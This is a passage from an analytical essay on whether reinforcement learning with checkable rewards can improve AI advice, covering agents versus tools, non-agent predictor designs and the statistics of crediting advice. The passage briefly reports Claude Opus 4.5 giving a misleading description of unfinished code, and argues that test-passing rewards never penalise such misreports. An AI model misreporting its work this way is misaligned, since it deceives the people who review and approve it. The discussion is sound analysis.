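A calculation with repeated attempts shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time. Over 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Training that raises its rate to 60% makes it far more useful, but it could already solve the problem given enough attempts. If the same training reduces its chance on another problem from 2% to zero, the model can now solve fewer problems in total. On this account, RLVR would help with advice mainly by making a model more likely to give the best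 of the ideas it could already produce, which could be very valuable to someone who reads only one answer.

Later work disputes how general this is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a planned order can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In a study described next, RLVR-trained models beat their base model on competition mathematics at every number of attempts up to 32, although the reversal that Yue and colleagues found may appear only with more attempts.

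*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the objection. Earlier comparisons of RLVR and RLHF changed the training questions and the kind of reward at the same time. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, always with 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. They scored answers to mathematics problems, ordinary chat requests and other prompts with either a program or a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model was not given the correct answers. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model.

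| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics also improved chat performance, producing 45% of the gain from training on chat directly on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. Other researchers trained a model of the same size on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects and all with known answers, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

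The last row is harder to reconcile with premise 1. Chat training improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training with an answer key did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like. Training with the answer key still scored higher on the hardest competition problems, 14.3 against 11.7. It also doesn't need the large collection of human preferences that the reward model depends on. The experiment therefore shows that a checkable reward wasn't necessary, but not that the two rewards take the same resources to produce.

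Both chat tests use an AI judge to compare answers, so they provide limited evidence about advice. The judge and a reward model trained on human preferences are likely to favor similar answers, which gave chat training some advantage on these tests. The gap on Arena-Hard remained, at 77.0 against 62.8, after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, but preferred answers may still lead to worse decisions.

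Other results suggest that transfer depends on the subject and on how the model is trained. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum levels of accuracy, which hold with high probability, for models trained in one domain (mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning) and tested in another. Training raised the minimum in 9 of the 12 combinations, including all three that tested general reasoning. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained on mathematical proofs with a textbook available. A model that learned for itself how to use the book also got better at searching for information, and gained 4.5 points on reasoning from unfamiliar domain knowledge. Models trained with a fixed way of retrieving passages did worse at search than the model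 they started from.

The coding experiment by Mehta and colleagues hints at what might carry over. Their model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Before training, its failed attempts on one of these benchmarks had typically passed 86% of the required tests. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model was better at covering every requirement and checking its own work. The researchers think the model already had most of the knowledge and learned how to finish a job. That habit would address much of what Greenblatt complains about, and it would also be useful in writing a policy memo. But all six benchmarks test coding, and nobody tested the model on a memo. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

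### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 is false if it means that reinforcement learning needs a program to check results, or that gains stay in the training domain. Yin and colleagues' small model is a counterexample to both. A weaker version is probably true: large, reliable gains are easiest to make on checkable tasks. This fits the difference between FrontierMath and the two rejected research papers, though money and difficulty could also explain some of that difference.

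A program's advantage as a grader probably grows as the work gets harder to judge. Raters can easily tell a clear and sensible answer from a confused one, and a reward model trained on their choices was enough to improve a four-billion-parameter model. Grading the agents' research papers took specialists who had already spent months on the same questions, and a developer can't collect millions of ratings from them. Judging high-level strategic advice looks more like grading those papers, while judging everyday advice is closer to rating chat answers.

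None of these experiments measures whether a person who took a model's advice was better off. A direct test of transfer would compare versions of one model that had different amounts of training on checkable tasks, using decisions whose results are already known. Forecasting allows a similar test, though developers can also train models on it directly.

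## Why a checkable task is not the same as an autonomous one

Premise 2 is that an AI can do most program-checkable tasks without a person. Being checkable is still different from being autonomous, because a program checks a task's result, while autonomy depends on who makes the decisions along the way. Software fits the premise so well that the two properties are easy to confuse.

### Four kinds of task

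| | The AI does the work alone | A person keeps the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Repairing a code repository until its tests pass | Writing a proof with a proof assistant; predicting a protein's structure; giving a single probability forecast |
| Hard to check | Running a business; open-ended research | Career advice; policy advice |

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, while the mathematician decides what to prove and how. Developers can score a predicted protein structure against one measured in a laboratory, and a biologist then decides what to do with the prediction. A business produces a profit figure, but it arrives slowly and depends a lot on luck. The table shows typical uses, and a task can move between columns. For example, an AI can write a whole proof by itself, and a programmer can repair a repository while an AI only makes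 suggestions.

Coding agents and career advice lie on one diagonal of this table. They differ in both checkability and autonomy, so comparing them can't show which property is responsible for the faster progress of coding agents. The other two cells help to separate the properties. If checkability is responsible, forecasting should have improved quickly even though a forecaster takes no actions, and autonomous research should have lagged. This is roughly what has happened. AI systems have reached about the level of the best human forecasters on standard questions, while the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced papers that earned clear rejections. Two examples aren't conclusive, particularly as open-ended research may simply be harder, but they don't suggest that autonomy makes a task easy to train.

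Developers who want better judgment support can start with the parts of a decision that a program can check. For the woman with the job offer, a model could forecast next year's rents in the new city, or the chance that her employer will lay people off. Developers could train both skills on past cases, even if nobody could score a recommendation to move. Developers who ignore the other cells might miss this option and conclude that they can do nothing until somebody invents a reward for advice.

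### One step or many

The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which treats an answer as a single step and an agent's task as many, also puts the difference into formulas. For a single answer *a*, training maximizes the expected score:

*J* = E[*r*(*a*)].

For agents, the survey uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. At step *t* the model chooses an action *a*ₜ while the environment is in state *s*ₜ, and chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend on both. Training maximizes the expected total reward over all the steps:

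*J* = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given for completing the task. Completing it on the tenth step then counts for 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and completing it on the fiftieth counts for 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61.

Neither formula restricts where the reward comes from. In the survey, the one-step score *r*(*a*) can come from a rule-based checker, as in DeepSeek's R1, or from a learned reward model. An agent's reward can likewise come from unit tests or be learned. Developers who train a model to give the right answer to a mathematics problem are therefore using RLVR without training an agent.

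A task with many steps doesn't have to be autonomous either. The survey includes user messages among the signals an agent may receive during an episode, so a person can be part of the environment. In a tutoring session, for example, the student might decide after every explanation what to work on next. The mathematics allows for this, and the reasons for leaving people out are practical.

### How a checkable reward produces agents

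Involving people in training takes time and money, which gives developers a reason to build environments without them. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) uses a simulated hospital record system for training, in which an episode takes under a second. Waiting for a clinician to answer even one question would make it far longer.

Leaving people out probably affects what the model learns as well as what training costs. Suppose a request has two possible meanings. In an environment without a person, an attempt that stops to ask which one is right gets no reply and fails, while an attempt that guesses passes about half the time, so GRPO will reinforce guessing. A developer could write a program that plays the user and answers questions, but the model would then learn to work with that program, which may behave differently from a real person.

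Checkable rewards also favor agents because using tools over many steps often raises the pass rate. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug 30% of the time when it writes only one solution. If it can run the tests and try up to four times, it will succeed 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming the tries are independent. In practice, the figure will be lower if the model tends to repeat its mistakes and higher if it can use the error messages to correct them.

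If attempts that run the tests pass more often, GRPO trains the model to run them more often. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four run the tests and three of those pass, while only one of the other four passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the attempts that ran the tests and −2 for those that didn't. The update therefore makes tool use more likely, even though the reward contains no term for it. This would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that their model became better at checking its own work after training on code.

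The same arithmetic discourages action when inaction passes more often. This happened with the hospital records.

### Clinical protocols turned into a checker

The tasks in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* are routine. Typically, the model looks up a laboratory result, applies a rule, and places an order if the rule requires one. Under the potassium rule, a patient with a level below 3.5 gets 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a level of 2.8 requires 70 units. If the level is 4.2, which is normal, the model loses 0.15 for placing an order. Clinical experts work on the rules once, and a 1,340-line program can then grade any number of attempts.

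Many patients in an earlier version of the benchmark needed no treatment, and a program that did nothing passed 41.7% of the tasks. Within 200 steps of GRPO training, the model passed none of the tasks that required an order. The researchers rebalanced the tasks, which cut the score for doing nothing to 8.9%. Their reward also gives partial credit for an order of the right type and subtracts 0.20 for finishing without using a tool. So the checkable reward didn't produce a useful agent by itself, and the researchers had to design the tasks and scoring to reward action.

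Even then, reinforcement learning helped little. Qwen3-8B passed 16.6% of the test tasks before training and 18.2% after, a difference that could be chance with only 107 test tasks. A copy trained instead to imitate worked examples passed 34.1%. On 10 of the 19 task types tested, neither the original model nor the one trained by reinforcement learning ever passed, so there was no success to reinforce. Some tasks also require an exact identification code for a drug or a referral, and every wrong code earns the same penalty, so the model can't learn from the penalty which code is right. The model was small and made only one pass over the training data, so these scores are weak evidence of what larger models could learn this way.

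These experts exercised most of the medical judgment themselves when they decided at what level to treat a patient and how much to give. The checkable task left for the agent was to apply the rule. The researchers produced the worked examples with an ordinary rule-following program, which satisfied the checker on 354 of the 401 training tasks. A task that such a program can usually do requires little further judgment. The paper limits its claims to carrying out protocols, and excludes diagnosis and cases where the right answer is in dispute.

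The checker didn't require an agent, either. With small changes it could score a message to a nurse, such as "potassium is 2.8, and the protocol calls for 70 units", and leave the nurse to place the order. That system would cost no more to train, and it would be a modest form of judgment support. Premise 2 is therefore wrong here about what is possible, but it does describe what the researchers built. They had an obvious reason to build an agent, since the tasks are administrative and much of the benefit of automating such work comes from not needing a person to do it.

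### The argument that tools become agents

That reason is half of a well-known argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen, and it has nothing to do with how a model is trained. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a 2011 suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could remain a tool. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can reject. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always have an AI summarize its calculation instead of acting on it, and that very capable AI would be much safer that way and still extremely useful.

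Branwen's economic objection is that people mostly want results. A driver would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. Under Amdahl's law, as one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't speed up take a growing share of the total time. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

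The person may eventually make the results worse too. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, strong human players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch errors. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the human errors of their opponents, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

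The other objection is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult will learn more than one that must take its data as given. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decide to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

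*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may give the AI a larger role. The plan should use all the resources the person has, and the AI is one of the most powerful.

The economic objection is as much a rival to the argument from checkable rewards as a support for it. If customers prefer agents, companies will build them even if there is a perfect reward for training AI to give advice, so rapid progress in agents will be weaker evidence about training than it seems. The objection is also weaker for some decisions than for others. The driver would be happy not to drive, but the woman with the job offer presumably doesn't want an AI to accept the job for her.

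The objection about intelligence leaves out a distinction made in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which divides an agent's actions, apart from writing text, into those that acquire information and those that change the environment. Most of Branwen's examples are about acquiring information or using computation well. An AI adviser could have all of those abilities, and could spend an hour searching for salaries, rents and school places before answering, without having any power to accept the job. So even if the best advisers turn out to research questions as agents, the person can still make the decision.

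### One coding model, with and without approval

Karnofsky's description also helps with a case that doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the work takes 40 steps of 15 seconds each, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. If the model works without interruption, it finishes in 10 minutes. If the programmer spends 45 seconds reading and approving each step, the work takes 40 minutes.

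The same model, with the same weights trained on the same reward, is an agent when it runs without approval and a form of augmentation when a programmer decides on every step. If she starts approving steps without reading them, the model is an agent again, though it runs more slowly because it still waits for her approval.

Training can still benefit one use more than the other. If the next version of the model works ten times as fast, the free run takes 1 minute instead of 10, but the run with approval takes 31 minutes instead of 40, only about 1.3 times as fast. The programmer could recover some of the difference by approving only the plan and the finished change. If each review took her five minutes, the faster model would cut the total from 20 minutes to 11. But she would have to judge much more work at once and rely more on the model's description of it.

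The training reward helps least with that description. A reward for passing tests trains the model to work out what to do, which both tools and agents need. An agent then only has to carry out the solution, while a tool needs the further skill of explaining it to a person, and a misleading explanation doesn't affect whether the tests pass. When Claude Opus 4.5 described its unfinished work for Ryan Greenblatt as an "additive approach", the tests still passed, but a programmer who relied on that description could have approved the wrong thing. So RLVR on code makes the model better both as a tool and as an agent, but it helps the agent more, even though both start from the same checkable task.

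### Designs that predict without acting

Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI that isn't an agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future in which AI systems provide an ever wider range of services, such as translation or design, and agents are only "a class of service-providing products". In his view, progress doesn't depend on agents, and reinforcement learning need not produce them. He also distinguishes taking part in every step from guidance and monitoring, which he argues people can do outside the main development loop without slowing it down. This partly answers the point about speed, since a person can make the important decisions without approving each small one.

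Drexler wrote before general-purpose language models became dominant in much of the field. The same model may now translate a letter, comment on a plan and book a train ticket, so whether a system is a service or an agent depends more on how people use the model than on which model they train. That makes his separation of services from agents harder to enforce, but it supports his claim that a system can have general ability without being an agent.

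Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more radical design, a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the ability to affect the world, and tries to remove the goals.

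Their example of a system without goals is a classifier trained to maximize the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it rains on 30% of days like today, the classifier does best on average by stating 30%. They say that a classifier does have a preference if its training counts one outcome twice as heavily. If rain counts double, the best answer becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%, which exaggerates the chance of rain.

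*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training method. The model learns from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The dataset distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. A computer can measure how well the model's probabilities fit the dataset without anyone rating individual answers. The design would therefore belong in the cell for checkable tasks in which a person still makes the decisions, but it covers far broader questions than protein structures.

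The predictor remains a design, and the 2026 paper states what labeling the dataset must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. The paper's main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, and doesn't show that the predictor would be as capable as an agent. The earlier paper partly answers the claim that agents learn more. Probability estimates can show which experiment would be most informative, so a predictor could help choose its own future data while somebody else runs the experiments. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well as letting an agent explore.

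Bengio's group also accepts that a predictor can become part of an agent, for example if a user repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. The 2026 paper excludes such systems from its safety guarantees. The 2025 paper calls for regulation and international treaties as well as technical safeguards, partly because competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous systems.

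One use the group proposes for the predictor is supervising agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the agent's software can block the patch if the estimated risk is too high. The same forecast could go to an engineer who decides whether to deploy the patch, with no change to the predictor's training.

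## Why credit for advice is hard to assign

A developer can score a forecast about a software patch once the patch has run, whatever the engineer thought of the forecast. A recommendation to the engineer is harder to score because its value depends on what she does with it. If she was going to hold the patch back anyway, even an excellent recommendation changes nothing. This dependence on her actions is the best argument for premise 3, the claim that judgment support has no reward that is fast, cheap and clean.

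### From message to outcome

Suppose the woman with the job offer reads a message, *m*, from an AI adviser. It leads her to a belief, *b*, for instance that the new company will probably survive. The belief influences her action, *a*, and the action and chance, *ε*, together produce an outcome, *y*. Her circumstances and character, *x*, matter at every step, including the last, where the outcome becomes a reward, *r*:

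*b* = *f*(*m*, *x*), *a* = *g*(*b*, *x*), *y* = *h*(*a*, *x*, *ε*), *r* = *u*(*y*, *x*).

For a unit test, the chain reduces to *r* = *T*(*m*), where *m* is the code and *T* is the test, because nobody has to believe the code or decide to act on it.

Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier step contributed to a later result. It is a problem for agents too, since a coding agent may take 40 steps and receive one score at the end. But the agent took every step itself, and the developer has a record of them and can restart the program from any step to see what a different choice would have led to. Advice affects an outcome through what a person thinks and then what happens in her life, and the developer usually sees only the message and, with luck, the outcome.

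The outcome alone isn't what he wants to reward, either. The value of a message is the difference it makes:

*V*(*m*, *x*) = E[*r* | *m*, *x*] − E[*r* | no message, *x*].

The second term is what would have happened, on average, if the adviser had stayed silent.

### Delay and noise

Delay slows training. It also adds noise, because more things unrelated to the advice happen in the meantime. In six months, the woman's new manager may leave, or her rent may go up.

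A standard rule shows how much noise costs. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a formula for the number of people that a trial needs in each of two groups:

*n* = 16*s*² / *d*²,

where *s*² is the variance of the outcome and *d* is the difference that the researchers hope to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When the outcome is simply success or failure, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* the average success rate of the two groups.

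Suppose that 50% of people with a job offer choose well without advice and 52% choose well with it. Then *p* is 0.51, the variance is 0.2499, and *d* is 0.02. The formula gives 16 × 0.2499 / 0.0004, or about 10,000 people in each group. Among a million people, a gain of two percentage points would mean 20,000 better decisions. If the developer can follow 10,000 people at a time and waits 180 days for each result, collecting results from both groups takes almost a year.

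By the same formula, comparing two coding models that pass 50% and 52% of their tasks also takes about 20,000 attempts, but 1,000 checkers that each need ten seconds per attempt will finish in 200 seconds. The developer can also learn whether one particular repair passes its tests by running them once, but has no similar way to learn whether one particular recommendation was right.

Training can make progress with less certainty than a clinical trial requires, as long as the better advice comes out ahead more often than not, because errors in single updates partly cancel out. In this example, the better advice would come out ahead about 81% of the time with 1,000 people in each group, and about 58% of the time with 100. A model can therefore still learn something from outcomes this noisy. But the example involves a single choice between two ways of advising, and a good adviser has to get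 a great many such choices right.

### Advice that people follow in part

The calculation assumed that everyone follows the advice. If only half do, and the others act as they would have anyway, the average effect falls from two points to one. The required sample is then 16 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 40,000 people in each group, and the developer's wait grows to nearly four years. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* states that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the share of people who take part. If 10% follow the advice, the trial must be 100 times as large as if everyone did.

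People may follow AI advice more often than that. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 British residents. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. At that rate, the sample would have to be about 1.75 times as large as with full compliance. But this rate is self-reported and follows a single conversation, and long courses of action are harder to keep up. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization figure that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

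Partial compliance also changes which advice is best. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model what a person does as a mixture:

behavior = *θ* × (the advice) + (1 − *θ*) × (her usual practice),

where *θ* is the share of the time that she follows the advice. They prove that even rare departures from a plan can make the result arbitrarily worse than either the full plan or her usual practice.

For example, suppose a baker could earn 1,000 euros by borrowing money and buying a second oven. If she borrows but spends the money on everyday costs, as she usually would, she loses 800 euros. She could instead earn 300 euros by buying a small mixer from her savings. The oven is the best decision. But if she follows each step of any advice half the time, recommending the oven, which takes two steps, is worth 0.25 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 800 = 50 euros on average, while recommending the mixer, which takes one step,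 is worth 150 euros. Recommending the oven is better only if she follows each step more than 61% of the time. Training the adviser on an answer key that lists the best decision would therefore teach it to give this baker the wrong advice.

A developer can't treat every departure from advice as an error. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. Yet their overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm that recommended boxes didn't account for goods that fold or compress, and warehouse workers packed some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. If an algorithm learned only from how such orders turned out, its recommendations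 might get credit for the workers' corrections.

### The result of not advising

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but the woman will decide about this job only once. A developer has to compare her outcome with those of other people, who differ from her in ways that also affect their outcomes.

The British trial shows how easily this comparison misleads. Among people who had discussed a personal problem, those who followed the advice improved more in well-being than those who didn't, by 0.11 on Luettgau and colleagues' scale at the follow-up. But people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. One plausible explanation is that people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better soon. A company that could see only the users who had discussed a personal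 problem might instead conclude that its advice was working.

Random assignment removes this problem, and when it was used, the advantage of personal advice disappeared. The people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation and about the same two to three weeks later. This shows that "users who followed our advice were happier" would be a bad reward, but not that the advice was useless. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, and general well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of career advice, since a good change of job may be stressful at first.

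Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone sees the result. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether her suspicion was right, which the biopsy would have shown. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on such cases, in which a rational decision maker can overrule a machine indefinitely without learning how good its recommendations are.

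### A trial with Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested business advice, where revenue and profit provide a natural reward. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafes, and randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing recent changes to the business.

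The owners reported revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began. These figures are very noisy. After the trial began, monthly profit averaged 25,844 Kenyan shillings, with a standard deviation of 31,157, according to Otis and colleagues' appendix. By Lehr's formula, detecting a 10% change in a single month's profit would take about 2,300 owners in each group. The researchers used far fewer owners by combining weekly and monthly figures, pooling the four later surveys, and adjusting for how each business had done before the trial.

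On average, the assistant raised performance by 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. But they had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that started above and below the median. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a *p*-value of 0.02 after correction for the number of tests, compared with 0.09 for the gain.

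Stronger and weaker owners sent the assistant about the same number of messages, asked about similar subjects and received similar suggestions, roughly two dozen for an average owner. But they made different changes afterward. Stronger owners described specific ones, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe or finding another source of power during blackouts. Among the weaker owners, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising reduce profit unless sales rise enough to make up for them. Otis and colleagues conclude that the assistant offered both good and bad suggestions and that the stronger owners were better at choosing among them.

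This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote. The explanation also can't simply be that discounts and advertising are bad ideas, because 55% of the stronger owners without the assistant mentioned them too, a slightly higher share than among the weaker owners who had it. The harm presumably depended on which businesses cut prices and how they did it. Two months is also a short time to judge an investment, because an owner pays for an advertisement at once but the customers it attracts may arrive later.

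### What the average would have taught a model

Suppose a developer had trained the assistant on this trial, using the average effect as the reward for how it gave advice. An effect of +0.05 would slightly reinforce the way it already advised everyone. But when the researchers capped extreme values more strictly, the average effect became −0.01, which would discourage that way of advising. Neither average shows the losses among the weaker businesses.

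Rewarding each conversation by that owner's own results would use more of the data, but it would also reward bad advice when an owner has the good judgment to reject it and does well. For example, an owner might receive 24 suggestions, ignore the one about discounts, rent out gaming accessories and have an excellent month. A simple algorithm would then raise the probability of every token the assistant wrote to him, including the suggestion about discounts.

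The developer could ask owners which suggestions they had carried out, then reward the assistant separately for its effect on weak and strong businesses. That would only help if the assistant could tell which kind of business it was advising. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this from the owners' messages. It was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always guessing the more common kind. The classifier had fewer than 300 owners to learn from and might have missed subtle differences, but the assistant apparently had little basis for advising the two groups differently. Having it ask about sales and profits before recommending a discount may be enough to fix this.

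Finding out who gains and who loses usually takes many more people than measuring the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that when two groups are equal in size, the estimated difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people. In the job example, that would be 160,000 in each arm of the trial. The Kenyan researchers could detect a difference with 640 owners because it was large, at 0.27 standard deviations in the working paper, more than five times the average effect. Advice that helps some people and harms others may therefore be easier to recognize than advice that helps everyone by slightly different amounts, if somebody thinks to compare the right groups.

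### Outcomes that people value differently

Profit at least gives the Kenyan owners a common measure. If the woman moves, she might earn 20% more and see her parents once a month instead of every week. Whether that is a success depends on the function *u*. Asking her beforehand what she wants removes part of the difficulty, but the move may change what she wants. After a year in the new city, she may care more about her career and less about living near home. She would then call the move a success, even though it was a mistake by the standards she had when she asked for advice. The developer has to decide which of her standards to use when rewarding the advice.

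Other people may also have a stake in the result. Alibaba's workers sometimes chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended, and researchers suspected they did so to save effort. Larger boxes cost the company money, so whether the choice counts as a success depends on whether the reward is based on the company's costs or the workers' effort. A model trained on that reward would learn to favor the company or the workers accordingly.

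### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even an outcome everyone agrees on can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice. A decision is good if it was the best choice given what anyone could have known at the time. The woman might join a company that had only a 2% chance of failing and see it fail anyway. Somebody else might put all his savings into one company's shares on a friend's tip and triple his money. Rewarding outcomes would discourage the advice she received and encourage the friend's.

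When good advice succeeds only slightly more often than bad advice, one result is weak evidence of which was given. Suppose half of all advice is good and succeeds 52% of the time, while the other half is bad and succeeds 50% of the time. After a success, the chance that the advice was good is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.50), or 51%. Larger differences take fewer results to detect, but a small sample can still rank the advice wrongly. If good advice succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 40%, and ten people try each, the bad advice will still come out ahead about 13% of the time and tie about 12% of the time.

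Credit is even harder to assign when advice concerns rare disasters. Suppose one house in 200 burns down each year, at a cost of 300,000 euros, and full insurance costs 600 euros a year. Going without insurance costs 1,500 euros a year on average, so an adviser should recommend buying it. Now suppose a developer trains the adviser with GRPO on groups of eight similar households, and in each group the adviser persuades four to buy insurance and four to go without. In 98% of the groups, no uninsured house burns down. The uninsured households in those groups are each 600 euros better off than the insured ones, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to the advice to go uninsured and −1 to the advice to insure.

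In the other 2% of groups, one family loses its house to a fire. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the fire makes very large, so the advice to that family gets an advantage of only −2.65, the same as one failed coding attempt among eight. The advice to each of the other seven households gets about +0.38. Over many groups, the training strongly favors going without insurance, and more data will not correct this.

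The developer can fix that fault by leaving out the division, so that a large loss keeps its full weight. The average reward then favors insurance, but by Lehr's formula he needs about 4,400 households of each kind to detect the difference reliably. In smaller samples, the bad advice will often look better because no house has burned down yet.

He could also ignore the outcomes and grade the decision itself. Anyone who knows how often houses burn can multiply 300,000 by 1/200 and see that insurance at 600 euros is worth buying. This is quick, takes little effort, and doesn't depend on luck. It works because fires are common enough across a whole country for insurers to know the probability, but nobody knows the probability that this woman will be happy in that city.

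### How human advisers learn

A natural objection is that doctors, career counselors and financial advisers face the same difficulties. They see few outcomes, often long after giving the advice, and those outcomes depend partly on luck. Yet we assume that an experienced adviser is better than a beginner. If advisers can learn from outcomes, it seems that a model could too.

But a good adviser learns much of what she knows from published research and her teachers' criticism, rather than from the outcomes of her own advice. A doctor who treats 100 patients a year for some disease would need two centuries to detect, from her own cases, that a drug raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, so she reads about a trial instead. When she was a student, supervisors also corrected her reasoning, usually before anyone knew how the patient would do. Language models already absorb the published trials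 when they learn to predict text. A large part of what developers lack is a good, cheap critic of the models' reasoning.

Advisers also observe the middle of the chain. A counselor can ask her client to repeat the plan in his own words and learn within a minute that he misunderstood it. A week later she can ask whether he sent the application. In the notation above, she sees *b* and *a* as well as *r*, sooner and with less noise. If he quits the new job after three months, he can tell her that the commute took two hours each way, and she will ask her next client about the commute. A training algorithm that received only "failed after three months" would need data from a great many clients to find the same pattern.

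She could be wrong about the cause, and experience doesn't always produce skill. The merchants lost money on average by overriding their tool, even though they worked in a business that records every sale. The weaker Kenyan owners had far more information about their businesses than GPT-4 did, but they apparently had trouble judging which of its suggestions would suit them.

Even so, the counselor's methods weaken the strong form of premise 3. The arithmetic in this section applies to a model that learns from a single number at the end of the chain, but developers don't have to train a model that way. A model could ask people what they understood, what they did and why it went wrong, and developers could train on the answers. However, bad advice can also satisfy these earlier signals, because a client may fully understand a bad plan and carry it out. In the British trial, people followed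 advice more than 60% of the time, and about as often when the stakes were serious as when they were trivial, so their willingness to act didn't show that they had judged the advice carefully.

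## Training advice on user approval, hindsight and simulated users

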